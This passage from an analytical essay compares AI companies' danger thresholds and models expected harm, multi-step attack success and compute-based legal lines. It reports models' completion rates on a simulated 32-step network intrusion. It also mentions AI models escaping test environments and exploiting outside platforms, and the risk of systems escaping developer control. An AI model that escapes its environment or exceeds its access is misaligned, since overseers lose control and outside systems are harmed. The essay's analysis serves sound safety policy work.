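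OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, whereas a "Critical" one could open up unprecedented pathways. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. In self-improvement, a model is High if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

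Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, comes closest to describing a danger level. The company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each "Critical Capability Level" at the minimum abilities a model needs for one of them. It treats a model below all these levels as posing an acceptable risk, much as the simple planner treats any stock below the danger level as safe. But it also sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that may appear earlier.

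Anterola, Ball and colleagues compared the three companies' thresholds in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) and tried to put them on a common scale. They conclude that the companies chose their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification. The companies also often rely on private tests, so outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company with loose or vague thresholds can then claim to be about as safe as a stricter rival, which puts pressure on the rival to loosen its own.

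The differences are clearest in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind is the only one of the three whose threshold describes harm. In the September 2025 wording that Anterola and colleagues quote, the model must give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's two thresholds describe what the model can do, without such a comparison. Anthropic has no cyber threshold as of version 3.4 of its policy. In its 2025 policy, the company described the danger but said that the exact threshold was unclear. It dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, but continues to test for cyber abilities.

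| Policy threshold | What the wording describes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: known and novel weapons | What the model can help people do |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | What the model can do, and how much people rely on it |
| Anthropic: automated research | What the model can do, or how fast AI is progressing |
| OpenAI: cyber, High and Critical | What the model can do |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | How much the model helps researchers |
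| Google DeepMind: cyber | How much expected harm the model adds |

Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's describe roughly the same amount of harm. A model could still meet the first and not the second if, for example, it could automate an attack from start to finish but good defenses kept it from adding much harm. They find no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level at the other two companies.

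### Harm as a product of three numbers

To compare a threshold about ability with one about harm, Anterola and colleagues convert both into expected harm. For each way of causing harm, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. They do this twice, once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without it, and add up the differences over all the ways of causing harm. (A further multiplier accounts for how widely the developer releases the model.)

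Suppose people attempt an attack 100 times a year, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and doing $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and triples the chance of success, the expected harm rises to $60 million, of which AI has added $50 million. Doubling the number of attempts raises expected harm by as much as doubling the chance of success.

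Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their central assumptions imply that giving the public access to a model that can sometimes complete a whole network attack would add about $67 billion a year. They stress that all the inputs except the baseline are their own illustrative guesses. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

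Expected harm also differs from the catastrophe in the stock model. Anterola and colleagues compare their totals with the $1 billion that defines a catastrophe in a California law on AI safety, but note that the law's threshold applies to a single incident, while their figures add up a year's harm from many incidents. A million thefts of $1,000 each would reach the same total without any irreversible disaster. A planner who cares mainly about irreversible disasters should therefore look at the separate pathways as well as the sum.

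Still, the formula helps show what a sharp danger level would require. If the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success all rise gradually with capability, so does their product. For expected harm to jump, at least one of the three has to jump, or AI has to open a new pathway that is already severe when it appears. OpenAI's two levels roughly match this distinction, since High refers to making existing pathways worse and Critical to new ones. But a new pathway may also rarely work at first and become reliable only slowly.

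### Why a smooth gain can look like a threshold

Many tasks succeed only if every step succeeds. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model has the same chance p of completing each step once it has completed the ones before. Its chance of completing the whole task is p¹⁰. Raising p from 50 to 90 percent therefore raises the chance of completing the task from about 0.1 percent to about 35 percent.

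| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If a model must get ten independent steps right to finish a task, raising its success rate per step from 50 to 51 percent adds only about 0.02 percentage points to its chance of finishing, while raising it from 90 to 91 percent adds about 4. Someone who tested only whole tasks would see almost no success for years and then a sudden rise, even if the model's success rate per step improved by the same amount every year.

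This curve has no special point, though. In proportional terms, it rises fastest at the bottom. Going from 50 to 60 percent per step multiplies the chance of success by six, while going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by only 2.6. The early gains are hard to see because the chance of success is still tiny after growing sixfold.

Whether a small chance of success per attempt can be ignored depends on how many people try. Suppose that each attempt must get through ten independent steps, that a single success would be a catastrophe, and that there are 1,000 independent attempts a year. If each step succeeds 30 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in a year is 0.6 percent. At 40 percent it is 10 percent, at 50 percent it is 62 percent, and at 60 percent it is 99.8 percent. Nearly the whole rise happens while a typical attempt still has less than a 1 percent chance of working.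 Whether this counts as a sharp line depends on how much each new model improves. If each one raises the success rate per step by 2 percentage points, developers will take fifteen models to go from 30 to 60 percent and will have plenty of time to see the danger growing. If one new model makes the whole jump, the danger will seem sudden.

The curve is less steep when failure at a step is not final. If the model can try each step twice, with independent results, a 50 percent chance per try becomes 75 percent per step, and the chance of finishing all ten steps rises from 0.1 to 5.6 percent. A second route past each step would have the same effect. Anterola and colleagues include alternative routes for the beginning of an attack, where an attacker needs only one way in, but assume that every later step must succeed.

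They also report test results that look a lot like the ten-step curve. Their main measure is a simulated corporate network that a model must attack in 32 steps:

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

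The average number of steps rose fairly steadily, while full completions went from none to six in ten within two months. Anterola and colleagues consider the first completions a change of regime because no model from before 2026 had finished even once. They propose full completion as the lowest of several minimum thresholds for all companies. Higher thresholds would apply to models that find unknown flaws by themselves and to those that break into well-defended systems by themselves.

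The change may have been less abrupt than it looks. Anterola and colleagues list the earlier models' success rate as below 5 percent, but a model that finishes one run in ten would still fail ten times in a row 35 percent of the time. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview had found three completions in ten, compared with six in the later one. The results also depend on how much computing power the testers allow. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off. Anterola and colleagues want to fix the budget in advance because a model that never finishes on the standard budget might finish on a bigger one.

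Their proposed rule is more sensitive than they seem to intend. A model crosses the lowest threshold when the lower end of the confidence interval for its completion rate is above zero, which they say prevents a single lucky run from putting a model over the threshold. But with the type of interval they specify, the lower end is above zero whenever the model has completed the task even once. For one completion in ten runs, it is about 0.25 percent.

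Zero completions can still be a good threshold. It is easier to check and harder to argue about than a rate of, say, 5 percent, which is partly why Anterola and colleagues choose it. A good policy threshold needs to be clear and to come early enough, and it can meet both requirements even if the harm it guards against doesn't begin at a specific capability level.

### The case for a real tipping point

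Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives the sharp danger level a mathematical form. The paper borrows from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that change abruptly when conditions change slightly. An AI system has a control parameter α, which might stand for its computing power, its degree of autonomy, or the strength of attacks on its safeguards. As long as α stays below a critical value, the system rests in a safe state. Above the critical value, the safe state disappears and the system moves to a very different one. The loss Y is therefore

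Y = 0 if α is below the critical value

Y = g(x) if α is at or above it

where x is the system's new state and g converts it into damage.

Perrier's planner worries that random fluctuations in α might carry the system past the critical value. The main result is that the chance of an extreme loss is then essentially the chance of crossing that value. The losses can also be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that rare, enormous events make up most of the total harm. If this is right, studying the sizes of past accidents is of little use, and the planner should find out what α is and keep it well away from the critical value.

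The answer depends on what happens just above the critical value, and the paper allows two possibilities. In one, the damage is greatest just past that value. Suppose the society in the running example moves from 40 to 50 and crosses the critical value on the way, so that the overshoot is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If the loss is 10 divided by the overshoot, it exceeds 10 with a chance of 10 percent, 100 with a chance of 1 percent, and 1,000 with a chance of 0.1 percent. The average loss is infinite. This is a heavy tail, but it means that barely crossing the critical value is far worse than going well beyond it, and it is hard to see why AI would work that way.

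The other answer comes from Perrier's worked example, a standard curve from catastrophe theory:

V(x) = x³ − αx

The system settles at a local minimum of V. The critical value here is α = 0, and above it the minimum is at x = √(α/3), so x is only 0.1 when α is 0.03 and 1 when α is 3. If the damage is x², it equals α/3, which rises linearly from zero. The slope changes abruptly at the critical value but the damage doesn't jump, so a planner who went slightly too far would do only slight damage. In this case, the damage can have a heavy tail only if α itself sometimes takes extreme values.

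Perrier assumes a jump without deriving it from anything known about AI, and describes what α represents as open to debate. The paper shows what would follow if AI has a tipping point.

A more concrete reason to expect a tipping point is that AI can speed up AI research. Suppose that each unit of progress makes AI systems good enough at research to produce another k units. Those produce k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, one unit of human progress eventually becomes 1/(1 − k) units, which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the total has no limit, and progress continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips.

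This is a real threshold, because a tiny change in k near 1 completely changes where progress ends up. But it differs from the danger level in the stock model in two ways. First, the change is gradual to begin with. After ten rounds of research, one unit has become 10.5 units if k is 0.99 and 11.6 units if k is 1.01, and a lab might not notice the difference. Second, reaching the threshold does no harm in itself. It leads quickly to higher levels of capability, which may or may not be dangerous. One reason Anthropic gives for having a threshold for automated AI research is that such research could make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly.

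We also don't know whether k will ever reach 1. New ideas may get harder to find, and AI systems doing research need chips for their experiments, as human researchers do. In Li Gan's law of motion, AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, with no threshold that sets off runaway progress.

### Thresholds on speed

The expected-harm formula doesn't work well for automated AI research. The formula needs a pathway with a number of attempts, a chance of success, and a typical amount of damage. Anterola and colleagues point out that automated AI research has no single pathway. It could worsen many risks, including misuse, loss of human control, and concentration of power. Estimating its expected harm would require estimating every other danger from AI, at capability levels that nobody has seen yet.

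They therefore look at the speed of AI progress instead. They choose a measure of progress, work out its normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. They think such a threshold would already cover what all three companies say about automated research. They found less agreement among the companies on cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic's policy has such a threshold. A model reaches it if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the rate of progress also meets the threshold, provided that automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. The company compares the current rate with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and with the rate it would otherwise expect. Doubling means as much progress in one year as the old trend would bring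 in two, so if training normally becomes effectively 9 times larger in a year, it would have to become about 81 times larger. In the running example, where racing adds 4 points a year, the threshold would be 8 points a year, and a lab at 40 would reach 50 in 15 months instead of 30.

A threshold on how fast capability grows doesn't easily fit the stock model, in which danger depends on the *level* of capability. Two labs with equally capable systems could be on opposite sides of the threshold because one got there slowly and the other fast. A lab could also go back below the threshold by slowing down, without giving up any capability.

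The speed is also hard to measure. An auditor using OpenAI's pretraining loss would conclude that the trend broke in 2026, but other measures would not support that conclusion. The auditor would still have to show that automation caused the break, rather than a backlog of ordinary research.

Anthropic (2026) reported similar trouble in February. It had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the then-current threshold for automated research, but said that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. By July it had rewritten the threshold twice. One difficulty was whether to count a case where overall progress stayed constant or slowed, but would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic decided not to, because other obstacles might continue to cancel out AI's contribution. The company wants the threshold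 to capture the beginning of runaway self-improvement, and admits that this has been difficult to put into practice.

The companies don't claim that capability comes in natural steps either. In 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define each new level of tests in advance, partly because its capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels." The year before, it had accepted rough predictions instead of a strictly measured safety margin because capability was improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it thought it might need precise predictions later. OpenAI's two tiers, Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, and the several minimum thresholds in the harmonization proposal all use discrete steps to approximate a continuous increase.

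### What a wrong guess costs

A planner can't tell from a graph of expected harm whether danger starts at a hidden threshold or rises gradually. In the running example the threshold is sharp, but the planner doesn't know where it is, so the estimated risk rises smoothly with every unit. The two cases differ after the move. A gradual risk works like the earlier hazard rate, so surviving one year at 50 doesn't make the next year there any safer, as it would with a sharp threshold.

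Suppose first that the planner believes in a line but the truth is a slope. The yearly benefit still equals the stock. Each year brings a disaster with probability Q²/24,000, and a disaster costs 400 units but does not end society. The expected cost is then Q²/60 a year, so the net benefit is Q − Q²/60:

| Level | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.75% | 15 |
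| 40 | 6.7% | 13.3 |
| 50 | 10.4% | 8.3 |

The best level is 30, but a planner who has spent five years at 40 has a 71 percent chance of having seen no disaster. A planner who believes in a sharp threshold will then think 40 is safe and move to 50, which yields little more than half of what was available at 30. A disaster at 50 may not correct the mistake, because a planner who thinks crossing the threshold is irreversible will see no benefit in lowering the level afterwards.

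The same belief can also make a planner too cautious. If the expected cost is only Q²/200 a year, the best level is 100, with a net benefit of 50. A planner who stops at 50 for fear of crossing a sharp threshold gets a net benefit of 37.5.

Now suppose there is a sharp threshold, but the planner believes that harm rises gradually. Nothing bad has happened up to 40, so the planner expects the next few units to do little harm and heads for 80, intending to turn back if harm appears. But no smaller harm comes before ruin to warn the planner. The chance of ruin on the way to 80 is 40/60, or two in three, and the expected yearly benefit is 26.7, compared with 41.7 for stopping at 50.

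Wrongly believing in a slope is the worse mistake because the planner may not get the chance to correct it. A planner who wrongly believes in a line loses something every year but can still change course. This doesn't justify acting as if a line were certain, because a planner who did so would move up from 40 to 50, which would be a bad move if there were a slope.

A planner who is unsure can weigh both possibilities. Let s be the probability of the slope in the table and 1 − s the probability of a hidden line. If s is below one half, the best level is 50 − 20s, so a planner who gives the slope a one-in-four chance should stop at 45. If s is between one half and three quarters, the planner should stay at 40. If s is above three quarters, the planner should go below 40.

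Waiting now has a use that it lacked in the simple model, because every quiet year at 40 is evidence against the slope. After twenty quiet years, a planner who began with even odds should put the probability of a slope at about 20 percent, and the best level has risen from 40 to 46. (This treats each decision as if it were the last.)

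## How the danger level moves

The danger level in the running example is hidden but fixed. That is reasonable for Diekert's reservoir, because the geology that lets salt water in will be the same next year. The level at which AI becomes dangerous, however, depends partly on how many people can use the most capable systems, what they connect those systems to, and how well the likely targets protect themselves. If these things change, a society that survived 50 this year can't assume that 50 will be safe next year. Almost all of the earlier advice assumed that a level survived once would stay safe.

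Some of the danger level's movement is an artifact of measuring the stock in compute. Researchers have measured this part best.

### The same capability for less compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast algorithmic efficiency rises. They put 179 models on a single capability scale and related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

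C = k × ln F + b

The parameter k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. When b rises, a developer can reach the same C with a smaller F. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. After two years it has fallen by a factor of about 36, so a capability that took 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.8 × 10²⁴.

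The factor of 6 is rough, mostly because k is uncertain. One Llama family implies a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used an older figure of 3. The formula also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to check.

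| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years for what took 10²⁶ | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a fixed capability C*. The compute a developer needs to reach C* is e^((C* − b)/k), which falls as b rises. A planner who measures the stock in compute will therefore see the danger level fall, while one who measures it in capability will see the stock rise and the danger level stay fixed. Both face the same risk, but the first might look for something that has made the world more fragile, even though nothing has done so.

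The difference matters most to a planner who wants to stop. Frontier models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year on Ho and colleagues' scale. If training compute stayed constant, better methods would still add about 0.3 a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). Freezing the size of training runs would therefore only roughly halve the speed of progress. In the running example, where racing adds 4 points a year, a lab at 40 would then reach 50 in about four and a half years instead of two and a half.

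Better tools and prompting around an existing model have a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests a model at 45, and a year of better tools raises what people can do with it to 50. Nobody has done any more training, so the training compute on record is unchanged. Anyone who still relies on the score of 45 will think that the danger level has dropped by 5. Testing the model again with the new tools corrects this mistake.

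Cheaper capability can also lower the actual danger level, because more developers can afford it. Even if three careful companies can handle a capability safely, three hundred others might not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware delivers about 1.3 times as many operations per dollar each year. Together with a sixfold gain in efficiency, that makes a given capability nearly eight times cheaper every year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $1.6 million in two years.

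### Laws that set a line in compute

Legislators have used training compute to define which models their laws cover. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI. All three state laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

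These lines are policy thresholds, and they stay fixed while the compute needed for any given ability falls. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer can match a model that is barely covered by California's law today with a thirty-sixth of the compute in two years, which is below both lines. The EU's line is ten times lower than California's, but at that rate the compute needed falls tenfold in about 15 months.

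This has already started to matter under California's law, which does not count a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations as a "frontier model", however capable it is. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic may still have duties under the law because of larger models. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the statement covers only *most* of the year's models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

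David Sacks, a former adviser on AI to President Trump, objects to compute lines for the opposite reason. He was responding to a federal bill that Anthropic drafted, with a line at 10²⁵ FLOPs. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he warned in October that the bill would eventually cover much smaller startups. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times the line. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that this figure is too high for most of Anthropic's models, but Sacks's general point is sound, because more companies will train models above any fixed line as chips get cheaper.

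How a law should adjust its compute threshold depends on its purpose. A law meant to cover only the few leading developers should raise the threshold as the frontier advances, but a law meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger should lower it, by about sixfold a year on Ho and colleagues' estimate. At that rate, a startup that trains a model with 10²⁵ operations today can get capabilities that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations two years ago. If those capabilities were dangerous then, and defenses have not improved since, they are dangerous now, even though the startup is far from the frontier.

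Someone also needs the power to change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without new legislation. California's legislators were warier. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, they removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers count as large and excluded models below the compute threshold, partly to satisfy opponents. An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold for fine-tuned versions of large models. It also had a $10 million cost threshold for those versions, which would have risen each year with inflation, while the cost of a given capability falls much faster than inflation rises.

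Some proposals for international agreements also use compute lines, with inspectors monitoring large computing clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the amount of monitored compute must either start large or keep expanding. backslashN considers Anthropic's disclosure very bad news for such proposals. Plan A, one such proposal, would let developers publish their methods, on the grounds that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ operations, smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be big enough to use those methods.

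The leading labs would still be easy to find. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A lab needs compute to run many experiments, train the finished model and serve customers. A follower who already has the methods can skip most of the experiments. Monitoring compute would therefore work better against labs that discover a dangerous capability than against those that copy it.

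### Who can use the model

A developer can lower the danger level in a single day, without training anything, by giving more people access to a model. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier on expected harm:

harm under a release condition = s × harm with a public interface

A public interface has an s of 1. Vetting users lowers s below 1, and keeping the model inside the company lowers it further. For downloadable weights, s can exceed 1, because users can copy the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards and build it into automated attack tools. In the fuller version of the formula, each way of causing harm has its own multiplier. That seems right, since an identity check probably stops a teenager more reliably than it stops a foreign intelligence service.

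Suppose that expected harm doubles with every 10 points of capability, and that the danger level is the capability at which harm reaches a fixed, intolerable amount. (This is a simplification, because many small harms can add up to a large total without a catastrophe.) Doubling the multiplier s then lowers the danger level by 10 points. Now suppose the society in the running example has survived a model at 50 that only vetted users could reach, and the danger level under those conditions is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100. If the developer publishes the weights and this doubles s, the danger level drops by 10. It then has a 10/50, or 20 percent, chance of being below 50, so surviving a capability under one set of release conditions does not show that it is safe under others.

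Release conditions can also raise the danger level a lot, at least on paper. Anterola and colleagues calculate that, for a model as good at network attacks as Claude Mythos Preview, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under a public interface to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That is about six halvings, or 60 points in the example. They find that only internal use clearly achieves a cut this large. Access for vetted users might be enough, but only if auditors confirm that identity checks, monitoring, refusals and protection of the weights all work well. Anterola and colleagues chose the multipliers themselves and cite no measurements for them, so the 1.5 percent is better read as a target for auditors than as an estimate.

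The multiplier describes misuse by people outside the company, but not the danger that a system escapes its developer's control, which can happen during internal use. The California Legislature allowed for this danger in SB 53, which provides for reporting any assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of frontier models.

### What raises the danger level

Defenses can make the same AI system less dangerous. An attacker needs every step of a task to work, so defenders can lower the chance of success by making a single step harder. In the earlier ten-step task, a model that completes each step 90 percent of the time finishes the whole task about 35 percent of the time. If defenders halve its success rate on one step to 45 percent, its chance of finishing also halves, to about 17 percent. To get back to 35 percent, the model would have to complete each of the other nine steps about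 97 percent of the time.

This advantage shrinks when there is more than one way past a step, as Anterola and colleagues assume for some stages of a biological attack. If two independent routes each work half the time, blocking one only lowers the chance of getting past the step from 75 to 50 percent. Anterola and colleagues also note that some barriers are physical or depend on hands-on laboratory skill, where AI models that mainly provide information help less. As long as those barriers hold, even much better information from AI may not raise the chance of success by much.

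How much cyberdefense raises the danger level depends on which attacks it stops. Anterola and colleagues' central estimate of $67.9 billion a year in added harm from public access leaves out defensive uses of AI, although a model that can find security holes can also help people close them. About 73 percent of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud, where they judge defensive AI to be most mature. If defenders offset three-quarters of that harm, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion, which would raise the danger level in the running example by about 11 points. If they offset all of it, about $18 billion a year would remain, mostly from the skilled attacks that are most likely to lead to a catastrophe. Better spam filters would therefore reduce the total harm considerably but leave the danger level for an irreversible disaster about the same.

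Safety research can also raise the danger level. If developers can reliably tell when a model is deceiving them, they can safely use a more capable one. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a safety threshold that rises over time.

Institutions can raise the danger level by being ready. In November 2026, after dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments and exploited flaws in outside platforms, California published proposals for stricter rules. Under the proposals, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors. These recommendations are not law. Shutdown orders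 would do little about downloaded copies of a model, so a state that wants to rely on them also has a reason to care about the conditions under which models are released.

### Standing still when the danger level moves

Suppose the society in the running example has survived a level of 50, so the danger level is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 100. If the danger level were fixed, the planner would stop at 50 and face no further risk.

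If the danger level falls by 5 a year while the society's stock stays at 50, a danger level that began between 50 and 55 will drop below the stock in the first year. The chance of this is 5/50, or 10 percent. If the society survives, the danger level must have begun between 55 and 100, so the risk in the second year is 5/45, or 11.1 percent. The risk keeps rising each year the society survives, and reaches 100 percent in the tenth year. If the danger level rises by 5 a year instead, the stock the society can safely hold also grows by 5 a year.

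| Year | Risk that year at 50, if the danger level falls | Chance of having survived at 50, if it falls | Level known to be safe, if it rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 55 |
| 2 | 11.1% | 80% | 60 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 70% | 65 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 50% | 75 |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 100 |

If the danger level falls, the planner should bring the stock down, but only by half as much. Lowering the stock to L in the first year gives an expected benefit of L(95 − L)/50, which is highest at 47.5. The best level then drops by another 2.5 each year. After ten years the stock is at 25, and the planner has an even chance of having survived. A planner who has published the weights of a model at 50 can't follow this policy.

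If the danger level rises, the planner should be more patient. A planner who has survived a level of only 40 no longer has much reason to jump to 50 at a risk of one in six, because 45 will be safe next year and 50 the year after. Taking any risk to get there sooner is worthwhile only if the planner values next year's benefits less than four-fifths as much as this year's.

In practice the planner may not know whether the danger level is rising or falling. If both are equally likely, standing still at 50 carries a 5 percent risk in the first year. After five quiet years, the probability that the level is rising would be two-thirds, which gives the planner good reason to be more hopeful about the long run. But the risk in the sixth year would be 6.7 percent, higher than in the first, because if the level is falling, it is now much closer to 50.

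The direction also depends on what people do during a pause in training, so a government cannot ensure that a pause helps just by ordering one. If developers stop training larger models but keep publishing weights and building better tools, the danger level for existing models may keep falling. If they hold back releases and do safety research, and the owners of important computer systems fix security holes, the danger level should rise.

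### When stopping is unsafe

If the danger level is fixed, all the risk is *transition risk*, which comes with each advance to a new level of technology. A falling danger level creates something closer to *state risk*, which adds up over the time spent at a level. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from state risk and argues that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster.

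In their basic model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology A, and it is above zero at every level. The chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is

S = exp(−∫ δ(A(t)) dt)

where the integral adds up the risk over all future time. If technology stops advancing, δ stays constant, the integral grows without limit, and S is zero. Stopping makes catastrophe certain in the end. If technology instead keeps advancing and eventually becomes very safe, the integral can be finite, and a faster society gets through the dangerous levels sooner.

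For example, suppose that every level between 50 and 60 carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe a year, and that the risk disappears at 60. A society that advances by 1 point a year spends ten years in the dangerous range and has an 82 percent chance of reaching 60 without a catastrophe. One that advances by 2 points a year has a 90 percent chance. If the slower society pauses at 55 for twenty years, its chance falls to 55 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

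In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticize the growing literature that treats stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

This argument fails if the danger level is fixed, because δ is then zero at any level already survived, and stopping works. So the case against a pause depends on some continuing danger, such as existing models spreading to more people or a threat from another technology that AI could help remove.

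The argument also depends on technology eventually reaching a safe state. If δ never falls toward zero quickly enough, catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances. Faster progress then can't make catastrophe more likely, but it can make it happen decades sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set timing aside because they are asking whether humanity survives in the long run, although it would matter a great deal to the people alive at the time.

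They expect a safe future because richer societies can spend more on safety. In their second model, a society has technology A and chooses a policy x between 0 and 1. It consumes A × x, and the hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where β is greater than α. If α = 1 and β = 2, doubling A while keeping x the same doubles the hazard rate. If the society instead halves x when A doubles, it consumes as much as before and the hazard rate falls to 2 × 1/4, or half its old level. A rich society gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it will eventually put much of its growth into safety. If this effect is strong enough, risk first rises with technology and then falls, and long-term survival becomes possible.

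A more serious problem with applying the argument to AI is that it covers an acceleration of *all* technology, including safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample. Let the hazard rate be A × x, where x now reflects safety measures that improve over time at a pace technology doesn't affect, so that x = (1 + t)⁻². If technology, A, grows as the square root of 1 + t, the risk over all time adds up to 2, and the chance of survival is e⁻², or about 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, safety improves too slowly to offset it, so the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

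Much of the disagreement about pausing AI is about whether AI speeds up the safety work that raises the danger level. Some of that work does go faster with AI, such as using models to find and fix security holes. Other work takes about the same time however capable the models are, such as passing laws or replacing old equipment in hospitals and power stations. A pause in AI lets society catch up if the danger level rises mainly through the slower kind of work, but if it rises mainly through work with better AI systems, a pause stops that rise as well. Speeding up AI alone is also different from the balanced acceleration that Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend. They say it may well be better to support vaccines and discourage pathogen engineering than to change the pace of all research.

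Transition risk changes the answer again. If each new technology carries the same risk whenever people first try it, going faster only brings that risk forward, and stopping avoids it. The simple stock model works this way. AI probably involves both transition risk and state risk. Suppose each further point of capability carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe when someone first reaches it, and staying at the present level carries a 2 percent risk every year. If 10 more points would make society safe, getting there carries a transition risk of about 10 percent, plus whatever state risk builds up on the way. The risk from stopping permanently would pass 10 percent within six years. But if safety took 100 more points, the advance alone would have a 63 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a pause of several decades could be safer for everyone alive during it.

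Good policy can shift these results in favor of faster growth, but only if someone carries it out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a sufficiently extreme policy failure can make faster growth more dangerous. Their model has a planner who chooses x for the whole of society and weighs the full harm of a catastrophe. AI has no such planner. Each developer makes its own choice and bears only part of the harm if that choice turns out badly.

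## Many developers and no single controller

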